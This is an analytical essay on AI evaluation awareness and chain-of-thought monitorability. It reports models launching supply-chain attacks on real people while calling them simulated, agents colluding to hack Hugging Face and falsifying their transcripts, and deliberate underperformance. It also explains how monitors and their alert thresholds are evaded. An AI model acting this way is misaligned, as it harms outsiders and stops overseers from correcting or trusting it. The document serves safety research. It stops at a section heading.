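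In 96% of episodes in one pre-deployment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to Phoenix Technology. Phoenix Technology doesn't name the test or explain how researchers identified these episodes, though they most likely searched the model's chain of thought.

A model can consider whether it is being tested and decide that it isn't, so Mythos 5.2 may have concluded that it was in a test much less often than 96% of the time. How often it considers this during ordinary work matters more. If it does so in 96% of tests and 90% of real jobs, its behaviour in tests is still a fairly good guide to its behaviour in real jobs. If it does so in only 5% of real jobs, its behaviour in tests could be quite unrepresentative.

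Such a high rate also makes the effect of suspicion hard to measure. In 100 episodes, only about four would contain no written suspicion, too few to compare with the rest.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. This shows that the model believed it was being evaluated and monitored. A model that believes this could tailor its reasoning to the evaluators, but a single remark doesn't show that Argon did so, or how often it thought it was being monitored.

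OpenAI found that agents write markedly less reasoning once they know of a monitor. This is stronger evidence of changed behaviour, because OpenAI varied what it told the agents. It doesn't follow that they misbehaved more or less. They may have been hiding something, taken the announcement as a hint to be brief, or dropped a questionable plan early and so had less to work out. OpenAI could narrow down the explanation by giving some agents an equally long but irrelevant notice, and by checking whether the missing text was the part a monitor needed.

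Short reasoning would be a problem even if its cause were innocent, because it is generally harder to monitor. Developers could avoid mentioning the monitor, but an agent might still learn about it from a blocked action or a company document.

### Why 29% and 96% do not form a trend

The figure was much lower in Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings, reports that the model's internal activations represented the possibility that it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite. This includes transcripts in which the model never wrote down that suspicion.

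The 29% and 96% figures can't be used to measure a change in awareness over the seven months, because they come from different tests and different models, and probably from different kinds of evidence. The choice of scenarios alone could make a large difference. Mythos Preview's clearest written suspicions came mainly in extreme scenarios, such as one in which testers told the model that a misaligned AI had stolen it, or in scenarios designed to signal a test. If a model suspected a test in 90% of extreme scenarios and 10% of ordinary ones, its overall rate would be 26% in a suite where 20% of the scenarios were extreme, and 86% in a suite where 95% were.

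Counts of models' written remarks about being tested can mislead. Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, not to a large change in its reasoning about tests.

Anthropic's later figures, reported in cheema's (2026) LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, are easier to compare with each other. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

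This is some evidence of a rise, because Mythos 5.2 is the newest of the four. But the 43% isn't directly comparable with the 29%. The April figure counted transcripts in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while the later figures count only those in which this awareness shaped a choice. A stricter criterion should produce a lower number, so the underlying rise could be bigger than it looks if the scenarios were similar.

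Anthropic's score is meant to cover both awareness and its effect, but a judge model infers the effect, and a transcript with a high score doesn't show what the model would have done if it had suspected nothing. As cheema points out, Anthropic published little or no estimate of how far awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or whether it made the model more or less careful.

The table sets out what each observation supports.

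| Observation | Suspects a test | Knows of a monitor | Behaves differently as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in a test in 96% of episodes | Yes, at least as a possibility | No evidence | No evidence |
| Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning | Yes | Yes, or believed it | No evidence |
| OpenAI's agents wrote less after learning of a monitor | Not measured | Yes, OpenAI told them | Yes, in how much they wrote |
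| Mythos Preview's activations showed suspicion in 29% of transcripts | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts | Yes | No evidence | Inferred by a judge model |

Changed behaviour is the most serious of the three for evaluators. Apollo Research (2026), which tests frontier models for safety risks, warns that such changes could hide dangerous abilities as well as dangerous tendencies.

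### The incident of July 2026

AISI's cyber tests in July show that models can also behave worse when they are aware of a test. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened, and disclosed it on 4 August. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

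Anthropic counted nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 overstepped. If that count covers the same challenge, all the other models together overstepped in one run out of 79, so the behaviour came mostly from Mythos 5, at least on this task.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code. Scientific American reported that the agents' actions were more severe than AISI had anticipated.

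AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking challenge, so the model had good reason to treat the situation as a test. But it mistakenly treated the people it was attacking as part of that test. It called them "personas" and wrote that they were simulated, which would have made them fair targets.

In separate incidents during Anthropic's own cyber testing, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. AISI's case is more troubling because Mythos 5 formed its false belief itself, on poor evidence.

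### Whether the mistaken belief caused the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up report from October, describes replaying the incident to test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. If it did, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers started from the point in the run where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added facts to its summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another system simulated the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked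 the model what it thought about the maintainer and about the limits of its task.

After about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it kept attacking, and with all 16 facts in the summary it still did so in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%, but even 4% is too high for something explicitly prohibited.

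The replay gives much better evidence about causes than the original transcript does, because the researchers changed the information and watched what happened. The belief that the maintainer was simulated seems to have been largely an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is hard to establish.

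The researchers also examined the models' excuses. Mythos 5, for example, often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. Every instance they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors had come from confusion, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation.

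This makes monitoring harder even when a model writes a lot. In the library, the agent might write "this is obviously a practice database, so the maintenance login is fine to use". A monitor would see the login alongside a reason for it, and would have to check whether the reason was true. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's monitor for reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning appeared to justify what it did.

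Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the replays that ended in an attack included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so there was often none to check.

### Newer models in the follow-up tests

AISI then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how widespread the behaviour was. It ran them in Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to play out a scenario for another. Each challenge specified a legitimate target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it, to test whether the model would target an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave in their chains of thought when they stopped short.

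| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
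| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did, but a low attack rate isn't always evidence of good intentions. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for text before it could finish.

AISI separately counted how often models thought their targets were fake and how often they thought testers were judging their conduct, because the first belief could raise the attack rate and the second could lower it.

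In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. It was right, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. It still broke AISI's rules for the task.

However, Mythos 5 wrote that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The models that behaved better were therefore also more likely to have worked out what AISI was testing.

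### Better training or better guesses

Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the newer Claude models' lower attack rates to better alignment, because those models might have become better at recognising an alignment test or more inclined to think about one. They saw signs of this in the replays, where Opus 5.5 wrote more about a possible alignment evaluation and didn't attack. From reading the transcripts, they thought awareness might partly explain Opus 5.5's improvement over earlier Claude models.

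Some evidence also supports better training as an explanation. The newer Claude models mostly stopped because an attack was out of scope or harmful, which is what a developer would want them to learn. eWeek also reported that Mythos 5.1 took fewer severely harmful actions in Anthropic's own simulations. Neither finding rules out that the models suspected a test. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has good reason to write about scope and harm, and Anthropic's simulations could also have aroused suspicion.

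A simple calculation shows how much work awareness would have to do on its own. Suppose a newer model is exactly like Mythos 5 when it suspects nothing, and never attacks when it suspects an alignment test. If it suspects one in a share *a* of runs, then:

attack rate = 60% × (1 − *a*)

Awareness (*a*) would have to be 99.5% to bring the attack rate down to Mythos 5.1's 0.3%. At 90% awareness, the model would still attack in 6% of runs. So awareness can explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.1 suspected an alignment test in almost every run.

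A model can suspect a test without writing about it. Mythos 5 wrote about an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as at least partly an alignment test. The question itself probably prompted some of those answers, but the gap is wide enough that counting only written mentions could miss many runs in which the model suspected a test.

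A mixture of the two explanations seems more likely. If the model suspected a test in 95% of runs and never attacked in those, and training had reduced the attack rate in the remaining runs to 6%, the measured rate would also be 0.3%. Training would then have greatly reduced attacks, but the rate in runs without suspicion would still be twenty times the measured rate.

The replays are another reason to doubt that training had solved the problem by Mythos 5.1. That model almost never attacked in the 100 new challenges, but it frequently did when it took over Mythos 5's half-finished attack, even in conditions where it said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. The replays may have seemed more real because they came from a real incident, or a model may find it easier to continue a plan than to start one. In either case, the 0.3% is weak evidence of what would happen in a long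 job where an agent has already gone wrong. Opus 5.5 is the exception, since it didn't attack in the replays either.

Researchers could separate the explanations better by giving a model the same task while varying how strongly it suspects a test. They could also make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic has repeatedly revised Petri this way to reduce how often models wrote that they were in a test. Anthropic expected unwritten suspicion to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much. Testers may end up removing only the clues that models mention.

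Another way is to inhibit the model's internal representations of being in a test, as Anthropic did in experiments described in its system card for Mythos Preview. If AISI's 100 challenges were run on Mythos 5.1 with and without such an intervention, and attacks were much more frequent with it, that would suggest that awareness of being tested had been holding the model back. The test would need a control, because interfering with a model's internals can damage its judgement in other ways.

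Until evaluators have results like that, bad behaviour in tests deserves more weight than good behaviour. A model that suspects a test may behave well because of that suspicion. When a model behaves badly, evaluators can't assume it knew nobody would get hurt, since Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

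## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR reported

Developers can read what their agents write during ordinary work as well as in tests, so they have evidence about monitorability that AISI mostly lacks. They also have more reason than AISI to present it favourably. METR doesn't sell models, but it depends on developers for access.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's tests come from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, and OpenAI describes them again in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. An agent performs a task, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the agent did, and researchers check that answer against the correct one. The three types of evaluation differ in how researchers establish the correct answer.

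In an intervention evaluation, the researchers make one change to the agent's environment, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the agent's answer. With the library agent, they could add a note claiming that two members called Ana Costa are the same person, then run the job many times with and without the note. If the agent merges the two records much more often with the note, the note evidently has an effect. The researchers still can't tell which merges the note caused, because the agent would have made some of them anyway. OpenAI leaves out results where fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

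A process evaluation uses a task with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to work out which steps the agent took. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor has to identify something that researchers can measure in the finished work, such as whether a program cheats its tests. Of the three kinds of evaluation, the outcome-property evaluation is closest to what monitors do in practice.

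OpenAI calls its score, the true positive rate times the true negative rate, g-mean² because it is the square of the two rates' geometric mean. Suppose the library agent follows the false note in 20 of 100 runs. The monitor flags 15 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80, so its score is:

0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675

If a newer agent writes less and the monitor flags only 10 of the 20, the score drops by a third, to 0.45. Accuracy drops only from 87% to 82%, so the change looks minor. But the score would also be 0.45 if the monitor still flagged 15 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 80. A lower score can mean that a monitor misses more or raises more false alarms, and readers need both rates to tell which.

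OpenAI tested Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Monitoring still worked better when Sol read Astra's reasoning than when it saw only Astra's actions, and longer reasoning was still generally easier to monitor.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Averaged over these evaluations, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter and often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and Astra more often wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared long pieces of reasoning of similar length.

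Comparing the models at equal length shows whether Astra's reasoning is less informative for its size. Astra's scores fall further below Sol's when both models use the same effort setting, a comparison that shows what a monitor would get in practice if someone replaced Sol with Astra and left the setting unchanged. At medium effort, Astra scored lower than Sol in almost every evaluation.

The length of Astra's reasoning doesn't fully explain why it was less monitorable. Astra remained less monitorable even when its reasoning was long, both in tests of destructive actions and on health questions to which researchers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified them in a way that seemed independent of the opinion.

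A monitor that saw everything, including actions and reasoning, still scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths. But a monitor that saw only actions scored higher on Astra, which seems to conflict with AISI's finding that newer models get past such monitors more often.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because AISI's sandbox figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2 and DERWENT, and the published account gives none for Astra. OpenAI also discounts part of the improvement. In one test, Astra scored better because it hid a violation less skilfully than Sol, though it tried just as hard. In another, it scored better because the monitor wrongly flagged more of Sol's innocent runs. But the improvement was real in two evaluations, where Astra's answers were more open about what had influenced them.

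OpenAI ran these evaluations without encouraging Astra to evade the monitor. It then ran others in which it told Astra to misbehave and, usually, to avoid detection. The table shows how the monitors performed.

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Monitor that read only reasoning | Monitor that also saw actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | A specialised monitor missed almost nothing |
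| Escape a sandbox and disable a monitor | Missed some escapes, mostly at low effort | Missed none |
| Attack a planted target | Caught every attack until Astra knew of the monitor, then fewer | Caught every attack |
| Do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge | Caught under 11% when Astra tried to hide it | OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none |
| Do badly on programming tasks | Caught none when Astra tried to hide it | OpenAI's production monitor caught 2.1% |

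The results in the first three rows are more reassuring than AISI's sandbox result, but AISI's monitor couldn't read the reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI and was a lead author of the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, commented on Astra's release. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, quotes him as saying that monitors with access to both "still work reliably".

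The last two rows are an exception. An agent that deletes a backup leaves an obvious trace, but one that deliberately gives a wrong answer looks like one that doesn't know the right answer. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose. A model that did this could make its dangerous abilities look weaker than they are, and evaluators might then approve it with too few safeguards.

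The sabotage result also has a weakness. OpenAI's production system ranks the problems it finds and immediately alerts the security team only to those in the highest rank. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that rank, so the system could detect it without anyone acting in time.

### Does hard misbehaviour still show?

OpenAI thinks the danger is limited mainly because of a test in which it gave Astra a software task and a secret mathematics problem, and told it to hide the answer in its code. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve each problem. It could solve them alongside the software task, but a monitor that read its reasoning and saw its actions always noticed. OpenAI took this as support for its view that Astra can mostly evade monitors only on tasks that need no written reasoning.

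*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that this doesn't follow, because an agent can use its chain of thought for the innocent parts of a plan and leave out only the incriminating part. It compares this to a revolutionary whose notebook contains train times but no mention of the revolution. The library agent could similarly write pages about which tables depend on which, and use them all to plan the changes it makes with the borrowed password.

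That objection seems right. In OpenAI's test, almost any written work on the secret problem revealed it, because the monitor had to detect mathematics that had nothing to do with the software. Much of the reasoning behind a harmful act, however, could also serve a legitimate task. The test is still good evidence that Astra can't conceal a long calculation unrelated to its work, and the borrowed login would still be visible to a monitor with access to the agent's actions.

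### Whether better behaviour makes up for it

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol but says it is better aligned. If a model misbehaves less, its developer can tolerate missing a larger share of its misbehaviour. The main figures come from a simulation in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its employees. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's.

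In one flagged run, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a service's secret credential in the settings and used it to read messages without asking, much as the library agent did with the maintenance password. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, but less often for most other kinds of behavior.

*Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI rests part of its case for Astra's alignment on monitoring the model's chain of thought, which has become less informative. A monitor that misses more of Astra's misbehaviour would also produce fewer flags. A rough calculation shows how large that effect would have to be. If *m* is the number of runs with serious misbehaviour and *c* is the share the monitor catches, then:

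flags = *m* × *c*

If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to be detecting Astra's misbehaviour only 47% as often as Sol's (34/73). A drop that large seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data, which are visible in the agent's actions, but more plausible for subtler deception. So Astra probably does behave better on ordinary programming tasks, but the improvement may be smaller than the difference in flags.

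AISI found the reverse in a different setting. According to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets in simulated hacking tests more often than Sol and GPT-5.5 did. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Both findings could be true, since most programming jobs give an agent less reason to break the rules than a nearly impossible hacking challenge does. Astra also often noticed that AISI's scenarios were simulated. But "better aligned" is too broad a description of a model that improved on one kind of task and got worse on another.

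### What METR found in a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation that included six days at OpenAI's offices and an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

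The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them to check how the tasks had been solved. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, an agent had falsified some records of its tool calls, always on a small scale. Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents* also lists attempts to conceal misconduct among the findings of OpenAI's 37-page report.

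Phoenix Technology reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads, but that their written reasoning stayed transparent in those cases. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

An action-only monitor depends on an accurate record of what the agent did. If the library agent could change the record of its second login, such a monitor might detect nothing wrong, while the agent's reasoning could still mention the borrowed password. In this incident, the action records were less trustworthy than the reasoning, even though people usually treat action monitoring as the fallback for when reasoning stops being informative.

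The transcripts come from GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. They are fairly strong evidence that models like these left their reasoning readable during serious misbehaviour. But Astra writes less than Sol and controls its reasoning better, so a similar incident with Astra might leave less reasoning to read.

In October, METR's Rein (2026) wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems still seemed relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, since recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. In one case Rein links to, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

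Known incidents are a biased sample, because an incident that left no evidence would probably never have been discovered. They show that monitors can catch serious misbehaviour, but not what share of it monitors catch. Rein wants developers to treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and to protect the systems that record them as carefully as other critical security systems.

### Other models

Phoenix Technology also reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, so the decline isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Without figures, though, readers can't tell whether Argon's decline was nearly as large as Astra's.

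It is also unclear why Argon was harder to monitor than Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Argon was among the current models that Cheng ranked below 3.1 Pro for control over reasoning, greater control can't be the reason. Argon might write out less of its reasoning, write it less clearly or need written reasoning less.

OpenAI's next release doesn't seem to have reversed the trend. The November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model also showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

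In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This concerns how well Anthropic monitors its models, not how easy they are to monitor, so it doesn't confirm AISI's trend, but it does suggest that readers should be cautious about a developer's public account of its own monitoring.

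### How independent the reports are

The evidence on Astra includes measurements by two organisations, though both sets appear in OpenAI's system card. AISI tested the model before release, and OpenAI published a summary of AISI's results. The table compares Astra with its predecessor.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics time horizon without written steps | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | AISI |
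| Obeyed a restriction on its reasoning | 48% | 93% | AISI |
| Obeyed a restriction, in reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% | OpenAI |

The last two rows are a proper cross-check. AISI and OpenAI got different absolute scores, but both found a large increase in control.

AISI's September figure of 30.9 minutes is lower than the roughly 40 minutes that Phoenix Technology gives for December. AISI may have changed the problems, the prompt or the version of the model. It warned in September that the estimate could be too high because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Both figures are several times higher than those for earlier models.

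AISI had too little time in September to test Astra as an agent, so it said that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring but made no claim about whether it would succeed. OpenAI's tests provide some of the missing evidence, but OpenAI chose the tasks, built the monitors and used its own model to run many of them. Such choices can greatly affect the results. AISI's later paper *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how researchers generated the attacks. OpenAI's near-zero miss rates could therefore be accurate for its tests but too optimistic about other attacks.

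AISI also found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in some long simulated hacking runs. Customers usually receive these summaries instead of the full reasoning, so a customer's monitor could have very little text to analyze even when OpenAI's internal monitor works well.

METR's independence also has limits. It took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their access to over a thousand full transcripts made their work much more informative than a review of published material would have been.

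Developers have commercial reasons to present their models as safe and their monitors as effective, so admissions that monitorability has fallen are more credible than reassurances. OpenAI had little to gain by reporting that Astra could evade some of its monitors. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. The claim that Astra is better aligned helps OpenAI justify releasing it, so it needs stronger outside support.

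OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra already is to it.

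## What training experiments say about causes and remedies

AISI saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves, according to Phoenix Technology. AISI also thought that monitors relying only on actions or written reasoning might reliably catch fewer kinds of misbehaviour in future. Tests before release can reveal such a trend but provide little evidence about its cause. To find the cause, researchers have to change how a model is built or trained and see what happens.

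The cause determines how hard a remedy would be. If a model became harder to monitor because of a training mistake, its developer can correct the mistake next time. If the cause is the same thing that makes models more capable, the developer has to give up some capability or find a kind of training that makes models easier to monitor.

### Better text prediction

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this:

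perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this loss as a measure of how well a model can compress the information in text, and notes that it doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning.

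OpenAI's study of November 2026 examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect a model's ability to solve problems without written steps and to control its chain of thought. It found that models with lower perplexity before their later training were better at solving problems without written steps.

One reason to expect this is that human writing is full of conclusions without their working. Suppose a training text reads "borrowed on 14 March for 21 days, so due back on 4 April". To predict the "4", the model has to add 21 days to the date and allow for the length of March, without writing out the sum. A model that gets better at such predictions has probably got better at doing the working internally.

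draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence in December and found a strong correlation between perplexity before fine-tuning and unwritten reasoning afterwards. The post goes further and says that improvements in perplexity consistently lead to better unwritten reasoning. That is plausible, but a correlation across models can't establish it. A model with more layers usually predicts text better, and the extra layers also let it take more steps in a row without writing. Newer models also have different training data, which may include more worked problems. A cleaner experiment would keep the layers fixed, vary only the amount of pretraining, and test each version without written steps.

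The distinction may not matter much to a developer. The aim of pretraining is to lower perplexity, and developers can do that with more layers, more data or more computing power. If all these routes also improve unwritten reasoning, models will keep getting better at it for as long as pretraining keeps improving. This is the strongest support for AISI's view in the training evidence.

It's less clear that perplexity explains the size of the jump in GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon in AISI's mathematics test was more than eight times its predecessor's. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or to training that directly targeted the chain of thought. One could check by fitting a line to the perplexity and unwritten reasoning of earlier models. If Astra falls far above the line, something other than perplexity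 probably contributed. OpenAI has published this relationship for its own models, and draganover wants the other frontier developers to do the same.

Both abilities are imperfect proxies, as OpenAI warns, so the study doesn't settle how often a monitor would miss something as a result.

### Recurrent depth

The same study found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning. The one that has caused most argument is recurrent depth, which Astra reportedly uses. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, runs text through some of its layers more than once:

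1. The first layers turn each token into an internal state, which is a long list of numbers.
2. A block of middle layers updates that state.
3. The updated state goes back to the start of the same block, which updates it again. The model repeats this step a certain number of times.
4. The last layers turn the final state into a prediction of the next token.

Nobody can read anything between steps 1 and 4. A standard transformer skips step 3. A looped transformer can take more steps in a row by reusing the same layers, which needs more time per token but no additional stored weights.

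Suppose a model has 10 opening layers, 40 middle layers and 10 closing layers. The table shows how many layers a token goes through in sequence as the number of passes through the middle block increases.

| Passes through the middle block | Layers in sequence | Compared with one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 140 | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 420 | 7 times |

This is still much less than full latent reasoning, because the model has to produce some text after the passes for each token. But it computes for longer between words.

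Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reproduces a TechCrunch account of reports that Astra's use of recurrent depth was limited. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the invented model above, two passes would stay within a factor of two of the unlooped version's depth, but three would not. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't work out from Pachocki's statement how many passes the models use.

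Some of the alarm was about future models. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, didn't claim to know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models, but pointed out that a company with a working loop could greatly increase the amount of looping. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, feared that models would progress to reasoning almost entirely in their internal states. The difficulty of training a model that loops many times may limit this, but it would be unwise to count on that.

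OpenAI says that recurrent depth did little to reduce Astra's monitorability. That could well be true for a small number of passes. But Astra's design and perplexity changed in the same release, so comparing it with its predecessor can't separate their effects. OpenAI could train two smaller models to the same perplexity, one with recurrent depth and one without, and publish the difference in unwritten reasoning.

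People who worry about monitorability might hope the loop was responsible, because a developer can leave out a loop more easily than it can do without better pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning and data written by models

A model's control over its chain of thought seems to have more than one cause. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase it. OpenAI's tests in March had suggested the opposite.

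Both findings could be right, because the side effects of reinforcement learning depend on which results a developer rewards. Training on mathematics problems gives a model no incentive to practise writing its reasoning in a particular way. Training an agent is messier because current models, according to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so the text they grade is less clearly separated from the text they leave alone. A model that learns to follow instructions in its messages may then start to follow them in its reasoning.

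OpenAI's observations during Astra's training fit this explanation. According to Korbak, the model's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across a few generations of OpenAI's models, control was also strongly correlated with unwritten reasoning. The two abilities may share a cause, or OpenAI may simply have improved both at about the same time.

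Data written by models could have a similar effect. If a company trains a new model on another model's reasoning, and that reasoning happens to follow instructions about its style or content, the new model will probably learn to follow such instructions in its own reasoning. Developers could test this by removing those examples and training again, which should be cheaper than changing pretraining.

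*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards can improve monitorability even when no one is aiming for it. This is plausible when writing out the steps helps a model reach the right answer. It would be much less likely when the reward encourages brevity, or when the model can earn the reward by doing something a grader would object to if it noticed.

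So the effect of reinforcement learning on monitorability can vary, and AISI's expectation looks less well supported for control than for unwritten reasoning. Developers could reverse the rise in control with different rewards or data, but they would first have to find out which part of their training caused it. OpenAI said in Astra's system card that it was trying to do this for future models.

### Penalties for what a model writes

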